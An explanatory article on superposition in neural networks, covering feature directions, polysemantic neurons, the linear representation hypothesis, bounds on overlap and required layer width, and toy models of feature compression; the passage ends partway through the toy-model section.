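# Superposition of features in feed-forward and recurrent neural networks

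## What does it mean for a network to store features in superposition?

Superposition is the hypothesis that a neural network represents more features of its input than its activation space has dimensions, by giving the features overlapping directions in that space. The hypothesis comes from interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs, where researchers needed to explain why many individual neurons respond to several unrelated things. If it holds for a network, single neurons are the wrong units to study, and researchers must find the feature directions before they can read the network's internal representation.

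### Activations, features and directions

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which is a row of neurons. Each neuron computes one number, its activation, by taking a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations, adding a constant (the bias), and usually applying a simple nonlinear function. The most common one in this subject is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero: $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. A layer with $m$ neurons therefore turns each input into a vector, a list of $m$ numbers that one can picture as an arrow in a space with $m$ dimensions, one axis per neuron. The number $m$ is the layer's width.

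A feature is a property of the input whose value the network may represent, such as "contains a dog". *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) found neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that detect curves at particular orientations. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) found a feature in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that is active on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. It is harder to say exactly what counts as a feature. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three working definitions. It was written with one of them in mind, that a feature is roughly whatever a sufficiently large model would give its own neuron, but it does not commit to that definition. In the mathematics, we avoid this problem by assuming that there are $d$ features and that feature $i$ has a numerical value $f_i$ on each input,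 usually zero when the property is absent.

Now suppose that each feature $i$ has its own vector $w_i$, the feature direction, and that the layer adds this vector to its activations, scaled by $f_i$, whenever the feature is present. Summing over all the features gives

$$h = \sum_{i=1}^{d} f_i w_i = Wf,$$

where $h$ is the vector of activations, $f$ is the list of the $d$ feature values, and $W$ is a matrix with $m$ rows and $d$ columns whose columns are the feature directions.

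The dot product measures how much two directions overlap. It is the sum of the products of the entries in matching positions. For vectors of length 1, the dot product is 1 if they point the same way, −1 if they point opposite ways, and 0 if they are orthogonal, meaning at right angles. For example, (1, 0) is orthogonal to (0, 1) and has a dot product of 0.6 with (0.6, 0.8).

The simplest way to read a feature back out of $h$ is to take the dot product of $h$ with the feature's direction. Suppose $h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2$, with $w_1 = (1, 0)$ and $w_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$. The dot product of $w_1$ with $h$ is then $f_1 + 0.6 f_2$. If feature 1 is absent and feature 2 has the value 1, the readout for feature 1 is 0.6 instead of 0, an error called interference. Orthogonal directions would produce no interference, but a space of $m$ dimensions has at most $m$ mutually orthogonal directions, so some directions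 must overlap when a layer has more features than neurons.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Nothing guarantees that the activations of a real network decompose into a sum like this. The claim that they do is the linear representation hypothesis. In the version that Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, give, one starts with a list of interpretable properties $\rho_1, \dots, \rho_d$ of an input $x$. A representation $h$ satisfies the hypothesis with respect to that list if there are directions $w_1, \dots, w_d$ such that

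$$h(x) \approx \sum_{j=1}^{d} \rho_j(x)\, w_j$$

for inputs drawn from the data. Only the step from feature values to activations is linear here. The features themselves, as Elhage and colleagues stress, are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input (no weighted sum of pixel values will tell whether a photograph contains a dog).

Early evidence for the hypothesis came from word embeddings, which are vectors that represent words. In some of them, the vector for "king" minus the vector for "man" plus the vector for "woman" is close to the vector for "queen", as if gender and royalty each had a direction. More recent evidence comes from linear probes, which are simple classifiers that look for a single direction in the activations that predicts a given property. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) cites probes that found such directions for sentiment,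 truthfulness and refusal, and experiments in which moving the activations along the direction changed the model's behaviour accordingly. But it calls the strong form of the hypothesis, that all features are directions with every desirable property, "almost certainly false" for transformers, the architecture behind most large language models.

The weak form, that some features are directions, has the opposite problem of being impossible to refute. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that a defender can always reply that a counterexample was not one of the "some". The definition should therefore include the list of properties, so that the approximation can be tested on data. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) usefully distinguishes two claims that are often made together. Linear representation means that the activations are a sum of feature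 directions, and linear accessibility means that a linear map can recover the feature values from the activations. A layer can have linear representation without linear accessibility, as an example below shows.

### Polysemantic neurons and the origin of the idea

If features are directions, the most convenient arrangement would put each feature along the axis of its own neuron. The ReLU gives some reason to expect this, because it acts on each neuron separately and so makes the neuron axes different from all other directions in the space. Elhage and colleagues call such a set of axes a privileged basis. Word embeddings lack a privileged basis, because if we multiply every embedding by an invertible matrix and the weights that follow by its inverse, the model computes exactly what it did before. There is therefore no reason for any single coordinate of an embedding to mean anything.

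Some neurons, such as the curve detectors, respond to a single feature, but Olah and colleagues describe a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. To check whether these share a subtle trait, they synthesised images that strongly excite the neuron. The images showed whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. Neurons that respond to several unrelated features are called polysemantic, and they seem to be the norm in language models. The post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* cites an attempt to have GPT-4 write short explanations of the roughly 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, an older and smaller model. The explanations captured more than half of the variance in activation for only 5,203 neurons, under 2 percent of the total. Polysemantic neurons also make the connections between neurons hard to interpret. If a neuron with five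 meanings feeds into another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships.

InceptionV1 also contains a clue about the cause. One of its middle layers has a clean car detector, which responds to windows above wheels. The next layer has no such neuron and instead spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues named this superposition and suggested that it saves neurons, since a later layer can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two rarely appear in the same place.

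The underlying mathematics comes from sparse coding, which the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field developed in the 1990s. Sparse coding looks for a set of vectors such that every item in a data set is approximately a sum of a few of them. The set may contain more vectors than the space has dimensions. In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2016) applied the method to word embeddings. They asked how one vector can represent a word such as "tie", which can mean a garment, a drawn match or an act of fastening. They concluded that the vector for "tie" is approximately a weighted sum of the vectors that the separate senses would have had, with weights that reflect how often each sense occurs.

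To test this, Arora and colleagues created ambiguous words by pairing unrelated words and replacing every occurrence of either word in the corpus with a single invented token. They then trained a vector for each token. With ten pairs, the trained vectors and the predicted sums had an average cosine similarity (the dot product after scaling both vectors to length 1) of about 0.9. With 30,000 pairs, enough to replace around 90 percent of the vocabulary, it was still above 0.7. They also ran sparse coding on real 300-dimensional embeddings and found that about 2,000 vectors worked best, with at most five used for any word. For "tie", one vector lay near "trousers" and "blouse", another near "scoreline" and "goalless", and another near "wires" and "cables". The method also assigned "tie" a vector near "soprano", probably by mistake, as often happens with the last one or two vectors it assigns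 to a word.

Elhage and colleagues, who know of no earlier reference to superposition in artificial neural networks than this, joined the two lines of work. The field lacked an indisputable case of superposition because nobody knows the true features in a real network. So they built small networks and trained them on synthetic features that they had chosen themselves and that were mostly zero. This let them check directly whether the trained networks represented more features than they had dimensions, which they did under the right conditions.

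### A definition in two parts

"More features than dimensions" works as a slogan, but it leaves out whether anything can recover the features. Ten thousand directions will fit into a plane if nobody needs the values back. Prieto and colleagues therefore define superposition by two conditions. Fix a tolerance $\varepsilon$. A set $F$ of features is in superposition if:

1. (Interference) for every feature $i$ in $F$ there is another feature $j$ in $F$ whose direction is not orthogonal to that of $i$, so that $\langle w_i, w_j \rangle \neq 0$, where the angle brackets stand for the dot product;
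2. (Recoverability) there is a single decoder $\psi$, meaning a map from activations back to feature values, that achieves $R_i^2 \geq 1 - \varepsilon$ for every feature $i$ in $F$.

The quantity $R_i^2$, the coefficient of determination, scores how well the decoder reads feature $i$:

$$R_i^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(f_i - \psi(h)_i)^2\right]}{\text{Var}[f_i]}.$$

The numerator is the decoder's average squared error. The denominator is the feature's variance, which is the average squared error from always guessing the feature's mean. A score of 1 means perfect recovery, and a score of 0 means the decoder does no better than that guess. Dividing by the variance is important for rare features. Suppose a feature is 1 on one input in a hundred and 0 otherwise. A decoder that always outputs 0 is right 99 percent of the time, but its $R^2$ is about −0.01.

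Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest interesting case, two features in one dimension. Each feature is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, independently of the other. Feature 1 has the direction $+1$ and feature 2 has the direction $-1$, so the layer holds the single number $h = f_1 - f_2$. The directions overlap as much as they possibly can. Still, a decoder that reads feature 1 as $\text{ReLU}(h)$ and feature 2 as $\text{ReLU}(-h)$ is exactly right whenever at most one of the features is active. It fails only when both are, since they then cancel and $h = 0$ looks like an empty input. That happens with probability $p^2$, and the decoder is then off by 1 on each feature, so its average squared error is also $p^2$. Each feature has variance $p(1-p)$. The error is therefore a fraction $p/(1-p)$ of the variance, and subtracting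 that fraction from 1 gives

$$R_i^2 = \frac{1-2p}{1-p}.$$

At $p = 0.1$ this is about 0.89, and at $p = 0.01$ about 0.99, so recovery improves as features become rarer. The best linear decoder, however, scores exactly 0.5 on each feature no matter how small $p$ gets, because it cannot discard the negative values of $h$ that the other feature causes.

So whether these two features are in superposition depends on how often they are active, on the tolerance, and on which decoders we allow. Prieto and colleagues call superposition linear when some linear decoder meets the tolerance for a feature, and non-linear when only a non-linear decoder does. The example also shows that a feature can be linearly represented without being linearly accessible. As Shi and colleagues warn, a poor score from a linear probe therefore does not show that a feature is missing from the activations.

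The definition is weaker than the slogan in two ways. First, it does not require $F$ to have more members than the layer has dimensions. The directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) overlap, but a linear decoder can undo the overlap exactly, so a pair like that can satisfy both conditions even in a layer with more dimensions than features. Superposition is interesting mainly when the recoverable features outnumber the dimensions. Second, the definition requires only that some decoder could recover a feature, not that the rest of the network uses it.

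### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

The interference condition concerns feature directions and makes no mention of neurons. A rotation shows why. Take two neurons and two features, with $w_1 = (1, 0)$ and $w_2 = (0, 1)$, so that each neuron carries one feature. Now turn both directions by 45°, which gives approximately

$$w_1 = (0.707,\ 0.707), \qquad w_2 = (-0.707,\ 0.707).$$

Feature 1 now raises both neurons, while feature 2 lowers the first neuron and raises the second. Both neurons are therefore polysemantic. But the dot product of the two directions is $-0.5 + 0.5 = 0$, as it was before the rotation. If the features have the values 3 and 2, the activations are about (0.707, 3.536), and their dot products with $w_1$ and $w_2$ are 3 and 2, with no interference. The features fail the interference condition, so they are not in superposition. Rotating the code back by 45° would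 make each neuron respond to only one feature again.

Neurons can also look polysemantic without superposition. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of a small ReLU network that learns to multiply two numbers $x$ and $y$. A natural method uses the identity $xy = \tfrac{1}{4}\left[(x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2\right]$, with neurons that respond to $x + y$ or $x - y$, and a four-neuron network trained on the task learned roughly this method. Each neuron responds to both inputs and so looks polysemantic, even though the network has only two quantities to represent and plenty of neurons to represent them. The post says that superposition probably accounts for a substantial part of the polysemanticity in real models, and acknowledges that it has no concrete demonstration of the alternatives in such models. Polysemantic neurons alone are therefore fairly weak evidence for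 superposition.

### Feed-forward and recurrent networks

The examples so far involve one vector of activations for one input, as in a feed-forward network, where the input passes through the layers once and nothing carries over to the next input. A recurrent network reads a sequence one element at a time. At each step, it uses the same weights to compute a new hidden state, a vector of fixed size, from the previous hidden state and the current element. The definition of superposition still applies, with the hidden state as $h$, but the list of features is different because the hidden state may have to hold both the current input and the input from ten steps ago in a form that distinguishes them.

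## Why must directions overlap when features outnumber dimensions, and what does it cost?

### The counting argument and its premises

In a space of $m$ dimensions, at most $m$ nonzero vectors can be mutually orthogonal. Suppose that $w_1, \dots, w_n$ are nonzero and mutually orthogonal, and that $c_1 w_1 + \dots + c_n w_n = 0$. Taking the dot product of both sides with $w_1$ gives $c_1 \|w_1\|^2 = 0$, where $\|w_1\|$ is the length of $w_1$. Since $w_1$ is nonzero, $c_1 = 0$, and the same argument shows that the other weights are zero. The vectors are therefore linearly independent, and a space of $m$ dimensions contains at most $m$ linearly independent vectors. If a layer gives each of $d > m$ features a nonzero direction, at least two of the directions must overlap.

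This argument guarantees only one overlapping pair. A layer with $m + 1$ features can give $m - 1$ of them an axis each and put the last two at opposite ends of the remaining axis, so that only those two interfere. The argument also assumes that the network represents features as directions and that every feature gets one, and a network can violate either assumption.

A network violates the first premise when it drops some features by setting their $w_i$ to 0. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, the readout includes a bias, so the model can output a dropped feature's average value. The average squared error on that feature is then its variance. For a feature that is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, this is $p(1-p)$, so dropping a rare feature adds little to the loss unless the feature is important to the task.

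The second premise need not hold, because a layer could store a list of the active features instead of a sum of directions. If at most $k$ features are active at once, $k$ indices and $k$ values are enough, however large $d$ is. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, points out that such a code is fragile. If noise changes the index 17 to 18, the decoder returns the wrong feature, whereas the same noise added to a sum of directions changes each reading only slightly. The jumps between indices also make the code hard to learn by gradient descent, which adjusts weights in small steps. The forum post *some costs of superposition* adds that if a code takes several layers to decode, the network has to use those layers for decoding before it can use the feature. Elhage and colleagues also suspect that nonlinear codes are generally inefficient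 for neural networks, but they list the question as open.

### A lower bound on the total overlap

How much overlap is unavoidable? Suppose all $d$ directions have length 1, and collect their dot products in the $d \times d$ matrix $G = W^\top W$, called the Gram matrix. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $\langle w_i, w_j \rangle$, so the diagonal entries are all 1 and the others are the overlaps. The derivation, which Shi and colleagues take from classical frame theory, uses only the trace and the rank of $G$:

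1. The trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) is $d$, and it equals the sum of the eigenvalues of $G$.
2. The rank of $G$ is at most $m$, because $W$ has only $m$ rows. So at most $m$ eigenvalues are nonzero, and these must add up to $d$.
3. Since $G$ is symmetric, the squares of all its entries add up to the sum of its squared eigenvalues. With at most $m$ nonzero numbers adding up to $d$, the sum of squares is smallest when each equals $d/m$, which gives $m \cdot (d/m)^2 = d^2/m$.
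4. The diagonal contributes $d$ to the sum of squared entries. Subtracting it leaves

$$\sum_{i \neq j} \langle w_i, w_j \rangle^2 \;\geq\; \frac{d^2}{m} - d \;=\; \frac{d(d-m)}{m}.$$

The sum counts each pair twice, once in each order. Equality holds exactly when the nonzero eigenvalues all equal $d/m$, and the directions are then called a unit-norm tight frame.

Five directions in the plane that point at the corners of a regular pentagon meet the bound of $5 \cdot 3 / 2 = 7.5$ exactly. Each direction has two neighbours at 72°, with dot products of about 0.309, and two more distant directions at 144°, with dot products of about −0.809. The squares are about 0.095 and 0.655, so each direction has a total squared overlap of $2(0.095 + 0.655) = 1.5$, and the five together have 7.5. If four of the directions instead point both ways along the two axes and the fifth lies at 45° to both, the total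 is 8.

The bound also limits the worst single overlap. There are $d(d-1)$ ordered pairs, and the largest squared overlap is at least as large as the average one. Dividing by the number of pairs and taking the square root gives the Welch bound:

$$\max_{i \neq j} |\langle w_i, w_j \rangle| \;\geq\; \sqrt{\frac{d-m}{m(d-1)}}.$$

With 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the right-hand side is about 0.03, which corresponds to an angle of about 88.3°. With a million features in the same space, it is still only 0.032, because the bound never exceeds $1/\sqrt{m}$ however many features we add. But each feature's squared overlaps with all the others sum to at least 9 on average in the first case and at least 999 in the second. Adding features is therefore a problem mainly because many tiny overlaps can add up, and how much they add up depends on how many features are active at once.

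### Fitting exponentially many nearly orthogonal directions

The Welch bound implies that some overlap must be at least 0.03, but it doesn't guarantee that we can find 10,000 directions with overlaps close to that small. The standard way to find them is to choose directions at random. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* includes a short proof that uses this method. A coin flip sets each entry of each direction to $+1/\sqrt{m}$ or $-1/\sqrt{m}$. Each direction then has length 1, and the dot product of two of them is the average of $m$ random signs. The signs mostly cancel, so a typical dot product is about $1/\sqrt{m}$ in size. Large values are very unlikely. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent random numbers, the chance that a given pair overlaps by more than $\mu$ is at most $2e^{-m\mu^2/2}$.

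There are fewer than $d^2/2$ pairs, so the chance that any pair at all overlaps by more than $\mu$ is less than $d^2 e^{-m\mu^2/2}$. As long as this is at most 1, some choice of signs must keep every overlap within $\mu$. Solving for $d$ shows that we can have

$$d = e^{m\mu^2/4}$$

directions, a number that grows exponentially with the width. With $m = 1{,}000$ and a tolerance of $\mu = 0.2$, this is about 22,000 directions. Doubling the width squares the number, to about 485 million. The guarantee depends heavily on the tolerance, though. At $\mu = 0.1$ and $m = 1{,}000$ it promises only 12 directions, fewer than the 1,000 orthogonal ones that we could have had for free. (Random choice may well do better than the proof guarantees.)

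Elhage and colleagues cite this mathematical fact in support of the superposition hypothesis. However, it concerns only pairs of directions, and a layer has to hold sums of directions.

### What a linear readout recovers

A linear readout assigns feature $i$ a vector $v_i$ and estimates its value by the dot product of $v_i$ with the activations. Substituting $h = \sum_j f_j w_j$ splits the estimate into two parts:

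$$\langle v_i, h \rangle = f_i \langle v_i, w_i \rangle + \sum_{j \neq i} f_j \langle v_i, w_j \rangle.$$

The first term is the signal. The sum is the cross-talk, which is what the other features contribute to the reading, and it depends on how much the feature's readout vector overlaps with their directions. If the readout is tied ($v_i = w_i$), these are the same overlaps as in the Gram matrix. An untied readout can reduce the cross-talk. For the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the tied readout of feature 1 picks up 0.6 of feature 2. The vector $v_1 = (1, -0.75)$ has a dot product of 1 with the first direction and 0 with the second, so it removes the cross-talk.

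This works for two features in two dimensions, but when $d > m$ no choice of readout vectors can remove all the cross-talk. Removing it would require the matrix $V^\top W$ of these dot products to be the $d \times d$ identity, which has rank $d$, but $V^\top W$ has rank at most $m$. Shi and colleagues calculate the resulting error for uncorrelated features with equal variance $\sigma^2$. With a tied readout, the total squared error is $\sigma^2$ times the sum of squared overlaps, so it is at least $\sigma^2 d(d-m)/m$. With the best linear readout, it is at least $\sigma^2(d-m)$.

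For the pentagon, the tied readout has an error of $7.5\sigma^2$, which is worse than the $5\sigma^2$ from ignoring the activations and guessing every feature's mean. The best linear readout shrinks each reading to two fifths of its size and reaches $3\sigma^2$, but storing two features along the axes and dropping the other three gives the same error. For uncorrelated features, overlapping directions therefore give no advantage in average squared error under a linear readout. The average $R^2$ over the features can't exceed $m/d$ in this setting, however sparse the features are.

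A linear readout can have a low $R^2$ and still be accurate enough for practical purposes. Take 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, arranged so that each feature has a total squared overlap of 9 with the others, and let each feature be 1 with probability 0.001 and 0 otherwise. About ten features are active at once. After we subtract a constant to correct for the average cross-talk, the typical error of a tied reading is about 0.095, so active features read about 1 and inactive ones about 0. A nonlinear step, such as a threshold at 0.5, would remove these errors nearly every time. Yet the variance of each feature is only 0.001, and the average squared error of 0.009 is nine times that, which makes $R^2 = -8$. $R^2$ is this low because features are rarely active, so their total variance is smaller than the sum of the small squared errors on thousands of inactive features.

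The rank argument also has an exception when features are correlated. In the extreme case, two features always have the same value $f$. If both are stored in one dimension with the direction $1/\sqrt{2}$, then $h = \sqrt{2} f$, and the tied reading $h/\sqrt{2}$ is exactly $f$, half of it signal and half cross-talk. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference. They show that if the covariance matrix of the features has rank at most $m$, so that the feature values vary in at most $m$ independent ways, there is an encoder for which the tied linear readout is exact, once a constant accounts for the means. The cross-talk on each feature is then a fixed fraction of the feature's own value. In real text the covariance matrix has only approximately low rank, so some harmful interference remains.

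This kind of readout also depends on the correlations staying the same. "December" can help a decoder recover "Christmas" because the two words tend to occur together. Vompa gives "Christmas in July" as a combination that a model may need to represent without that help.

### Removing cross-talk with a ReLU

The earlier example, which stores two binary features as $+1$ and $-1$ in one dimension so that $h = f_1 - f_2$, shows how much a nonlinear readout can help. The ReLU readout fails only when both features are active, so its average squared error is $p^2$ per feature, or $2p^2$ in total. Giving feature 1 the whole dimension and dropping feature 2 instead produces an average squared error of $p$ if the decoder outputs 0 for the dropped feature, and $p(1-p)$ if it outputs the mean.

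With $p = 0.05$, the options compare as follows:

| Code and readout | Total squared error | Value at $p = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|
| Both features stored, ReLU readout | $2p^2$ | 0.005 |
| Both features stored, best linear readout | $p(1-p)$ | 0.0475 |
| One feature dropped, decoder outputs its mean | $p(1-p)$ | 0.0475 |
| One feature dropped, decoder outputs 0 | $p$ | 0.05 |

Superposition with a ReLU thus reduces the error by a factor of about ten. It has a lower error than outputting zero whenever $p < 1/2$, and a lower error than outputting the mean, which is a fairer baseline, whenever $p < 1/3$.

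The best linear readout does no better than dropping a feature. Its estimate of feature 1 is $p + h/2$, because $h$ has variance $2p(1-p)$ and covariance $p(1-p)$ with $f_1$. At $p = 0.05$, the estimate is 0.55 when only feature 1 is active and −0.45 when only feature 2 is active, while the correct values are 1 and 0. Errors of this size keep its $R^2$ at 1/2 however rare the features are. The linear readout makes a substantial error whenever either feature is active, which happens with probability about $2p$. The ReLU readout makes one only when both are active, which happens with probability $p^2$, so it benefits much more from sparsity.

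The ReLU works here because all the interference is negative and the features never are. If $f_1$ could be −1, it would have the same encoding as $f_2 = 1$. In the pentagon, some of the interference is positive. When a single feature is active with value 1, the five tied readings are 1, 0.309, 0.309, −0.809 and −0.809. The ReLU removes the last two. Adding a bias of −0.309 before the ReLU removes the other two as well, but it also lowers the active feature's reading to 0.691. Multiplying the output by a constant can restore the value 1, but it can't correct every other value at the same time, and an active feature with a small enough value would be removed along with the interference.

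### Inputs that no decoder can tell apart

Three directions at 120° to one another, the most evenly spread arrangement in the plane, have dot products of $-1/2$. Suppose the features are never negative. If only feature 1 is active, with value $t$, the tied readings are $t$, $-t/2$ and $-t/2$. The ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, so the layer recovers all three features exactly from two dimensions, for any $t$.

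If features 1 and 2 are both active with value $t$, the readings are $t/2$, $t/2$ and $-t$. The ReLU readout identifies the right features but halves their values. A decoder that assumes at least one feature is zero can recover the correct values, because two inputs produce the same activations only when they differ by the same amount in all three features.

But if all three features are active with value $t$, the activations are $t(w_1 + w_2 + w_3) = 0$. Shi and colleagues use this case to show a limit on all decoders. An empty input produces the same activations, so no decoder can distinguish the two inputs. The larger $t$ is, the larger the error on at least one of them.

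Every layer with $d > m$ has collisions like this one. Because $W$ has more columns than rows, some nonzero list of numbers $z$ satisfies $Wz = 0$, and adding $z$ to the feature values leaves the activations unchanged. (With finite numerical precision, inputs whose activations are very close can collide too.) Whether the features can be recovered therefore depends on which inputs occur. Inputs are usually assumed to be $k$-sparse, meaning that at most $k$ of the $d$ features are nonzero. Two $k$-sparse inputs can differ in at most $2k$ features, so they never collide if every nonzero $z$ with $Wz = 0$ has more than $2k$ nonzero entries. In the 120° arrangement, every such $z$ is a multiple of (1, 1, 1) and has three nonzero entries, so the condition holds for $k = 1$ but not for $k = 2$.

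### How wide must the layer be?

Ruling out collisions makes recovery possible in principle, but a real decoder may need many more dimensions to carry it out. The known guarantees give the sufficient width up to a constant factor:

| Decoder | What it achieves | Sufficient width | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One linear map | Error below $\varepsilon$ on every $k$-sparse input | $k^2 \log d$ | Feature values between −1 and 1; suitably chosen directions |
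| One linear map | Error below $\varepsilon$ with high probability, for a given set of $k$ active features | $k \log d$ | Feature values between −1 and 1; random directions, chosen independently of the features' values |
| Sparse optimization | Exact recovery of every $k$-sparse input | $k \log(d/k)$ | Known directions with the restricted isometry property (explained below) |

The first guarantee follows from the packing result. If no two directions overlap by more than $\mu$, then $k$ active features produce cross-talk of at most $k\mu$, so setting $\mu = \varepsilon/k$ keeps it within the tolerance $\varepsilon$. Rearranging $d = e^{m\mu^2/4}$ then gives a width of $4k^2 \ln d / \varepsilon^2$. With ten active features and a tolerance of 0.5, the formula gives about 22,000 dimensions for a million features and about 33,000 for a billion. For 10,000 features it gives almost 15,000 dimensions,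 which is more than the 10,000 needed to give every feature its own.

Could a cleverer linear scheme avoid the factor $k^2$? The argument above uses a tied readout, and an untied one allows surprising arrangements. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* constructs a code in which all the feature directions are nearly parallel, all the readout vectors are nearly parallel too, and linear recovery still works. The trick is to start with nearly orthogonal vectors, add one large shared vector to every feature direction, and add a different one, nearly orthogonal to the first, to every readout vector. So showing that many directions must overlap does not by itself show that linear recovery fails. (Codes like this need long vectors. If the lengths are close to 1 and the tolerance is small, different features must have nearly orthogonal directions after all.)

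*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* nevertheless proves that any linear encoder and any linear decoder need a width of order at least

$$\frac{k^2}{\log k} \log \frac{d}{k},$$

which nearly matches the upper bound. The proof requires the tolerance to exceed $\sqrt{5}\,k^{3/2}/\sqrt{d}$, a mild condition when $d$ is large. In the form that Shi and colleagues give, it applies to a fixed tolerance below 1/2, with $k$ at least 2 and growing no faster than $\log d$. It starts from a theorem by the mathematician Noga Alon, which implies that a matrix of low rank with ones on its diagonal must have a large entry somewhere else. If the layer is too narrow, every group of about $d/(4k+1)$ features must then contain a pair in which one feature's readout picks up more than $\varepsilon/k$ of the other. A theorem on graphs by Pál Turán turns this into a statement about a single feature, namely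 that some readout picks up at least $2k$ others by that much. At least $k$ of these contributions have the same sign. When those $k$ features are all active, they add up to more than $\varepsilon$.

Adding a bias and a ReLU doesn't avoid this bound. Suppose that the features are binary and that the ReLU's output is positive exactly when the feature is active. Then the linear part's output must already exceed a fixed threshold exactly when the feature is active, so the ReLU doesn't help detect it. The ReLU made a large difference in the one-dimensional example because the error there was averaged over sparse inputs, which rarely have both features active. The example fails on inputs that do, so it doesn't satisfy a guarantee that covers every input.

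For the same reason, the $k^2$ bound is probably too pessimistic for typical inputs. In the worst case, the cross-talk from $k$ features all has the same sign, and the total grows like $k$. If the signs are random, the contributions partly cancel, and the total grows only like $\sqrt{k}$. With overlaps of typical size $1/\sqrt{m}$, the total is about $k/\sqrt{m}$ in the first case and $\sqrt{k/m}$ in the second. Keeping it small therefore requires the width $m$ to grow like $k^2$ in the worst case, but only like $k$ when the signs are random.

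Vompa makes this precise. For directions chosen uniformly at random and any fixed set of $k$ active features, a tied linear readout has an error below $\varepsilon$ on every feature, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, if there is no noise and

$$m \geq \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2} \ln \frac{2d}{\delta}.$$

For a million features, ten of them active, a tolerance of 0.5 and a failure probability of 1 percent, this comes to about 1,500 dimensions instead of 22,000. The forum post *some costs of superposition* uses the same random-walk argument to estimate that a layer can have at most about $m/(8 \ln d)$ features active at once, or 13 for 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions. This estimate is probably conservative, because the post treats an overlap of $\sqrt{8 \ln d / m}$, or 0.27 here, as typical. Random directions typically overlap by only 0.03, and 0.27 is closer to an upper limit on the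 largest overlap between any two of them.

Vompa also tested the theory in simulations with up to 4,096 features, 512 dimensions and 24 active features, running 40,000 trials per setting. A sharper estimate, based on treating the interference as normally distributed, came close to the observed failure rate when failures were rare. Like the theory, the simulations used random directions, and the guarantee doesn't cover a trained network in which features that often occur together also have strongly overlapping directions.

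Sparse optimization replaces the decoder's fixed linear map with a search for a sparse list of feature values that would produce the given activations. Trying every possible set of active features is infeasible, since there are more than $10^{53}$ ways to choose 10 features from a million. Compressed sensing instead finds, among all lists $f'$ with $Wf' = h$, the one with the smallest sum of absolute values $\sum_i |f'_i|$. A computer can solve this problem efficiently, and under the right conditions the solution is exactly the original $f$.

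The standard condition, the restricted isometry property, requires $W$ to roughly preserve the length of every vector with at most $2k$ nonzero entries. One sufficient version allows the squared length to change by a factor between $1 - \delta$ and $1 + \delta$, with $\delta$ below $\sqrt{2} - 1 \approx 0.41$. Two different $k$-sparse inputs then always produce different activations, and recovery also tolerates bounded noise. Random matrices have the property with high probability at a width of order $k \log(d/k)$. So a width only linear in $k$ is enough for the decoder to recover every $k$-sparse input, as the first guarantee requires.

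Applying this to neural networks raises two difficulties. First, the decoder must know $W$. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) calls this assumption unrealistic for someone studying a trained network, who has to estimate the feature directions from the activations, for example by sparse coding. Second, the next layer of a network applies only one linear map and a simple nonlinearity, which is much less powerful than solving an optimization problem. Several layers together may be able to do more. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can implement iterative algorithms for sparse recovery, but the proof is not evidence that trained models do so.

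All these widths grow only logarithmically with $d$, so a layer could hold exponentially many features if the number active at once stayed fixed as $d$ grew. If each feature is instead active with a fixed probability $p$, then about $k = pd$ are active at once. Elhage and colleagues substitute this into the lower bounds from compressed sensing, which have the same form $k \log(d/k)$, and find that the width must grow at least in proportion to $d\,p \log(1/p)$. A layer of width $m$ can then hold at most about $m / (p \ln(1/p))$ features, up to a constant factor. Ignoring that factor, the limit is about 22 features per dimension for $p = 0.01$ and about 145 for $p = 0.001$, regardless of the layer's width.

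## When does training make a feed-forward network share dimensions?

So far we have chosen the feature directions by hand. Elhage and colleagues studied whether gradient descent finds overlapping directions without help, using networks small enough to inspect completely.

### The ReLU toy model

The experiment runs as follows.

1. Draw an input. Each of the $d$ features is independently 0 with probability $1-p$, and otherwise takes a random value spread evenly between 0 and 1.
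2. Squeeze the features through a bottleneck of width $m < d$, which gives $h = Wf$.
3. Reconstruct the features as $\hat f = \text{ReLU}(W^\top W f + b)$. The readout is tied, and $b$ is a list of $d$ trainable biases.
4. Score the reconstruction with the squared error $L = \sum_i I_i (f_i - \hat f_i)^2$, where the importance $I_i$ sets how much an error on feature $i$ counts.
5. Adjust $W$ and $b$ by gradient descent, and repeat with new inputs.

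After training, $W^\top W$ shows how the features are arranged. A feature is represented if its direction has length close to 1 and dropped if the length is close to 0. The loss has no term that directly rewards or penalizes overlap, so any overlap must appear because it reduces the reconstruction error. The sparsity, the surplus of features and the unequal importances are assumptions about real data. Sparsity, for example, reflects the fact that most positions in an image contain no dog's head.

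For comparison, Elhage and colleagues also trained a linear model, which is identical except that it lacks the ReLU. As we saw earlier, overlap gives a linear readout no advantage when the features are uncorrelated. With unequal importances, what remains to be settled is which features the model keeps. Suppose the features have equal variance $\sigma^2$ and the biases take care of their means. The expected loss is then

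$$\sigma^2 \left[ \sum_i I_i \left(1 - \|w_i\|^2\right)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} I_j \langle w_i, w_j \rangle^2 \right].$$

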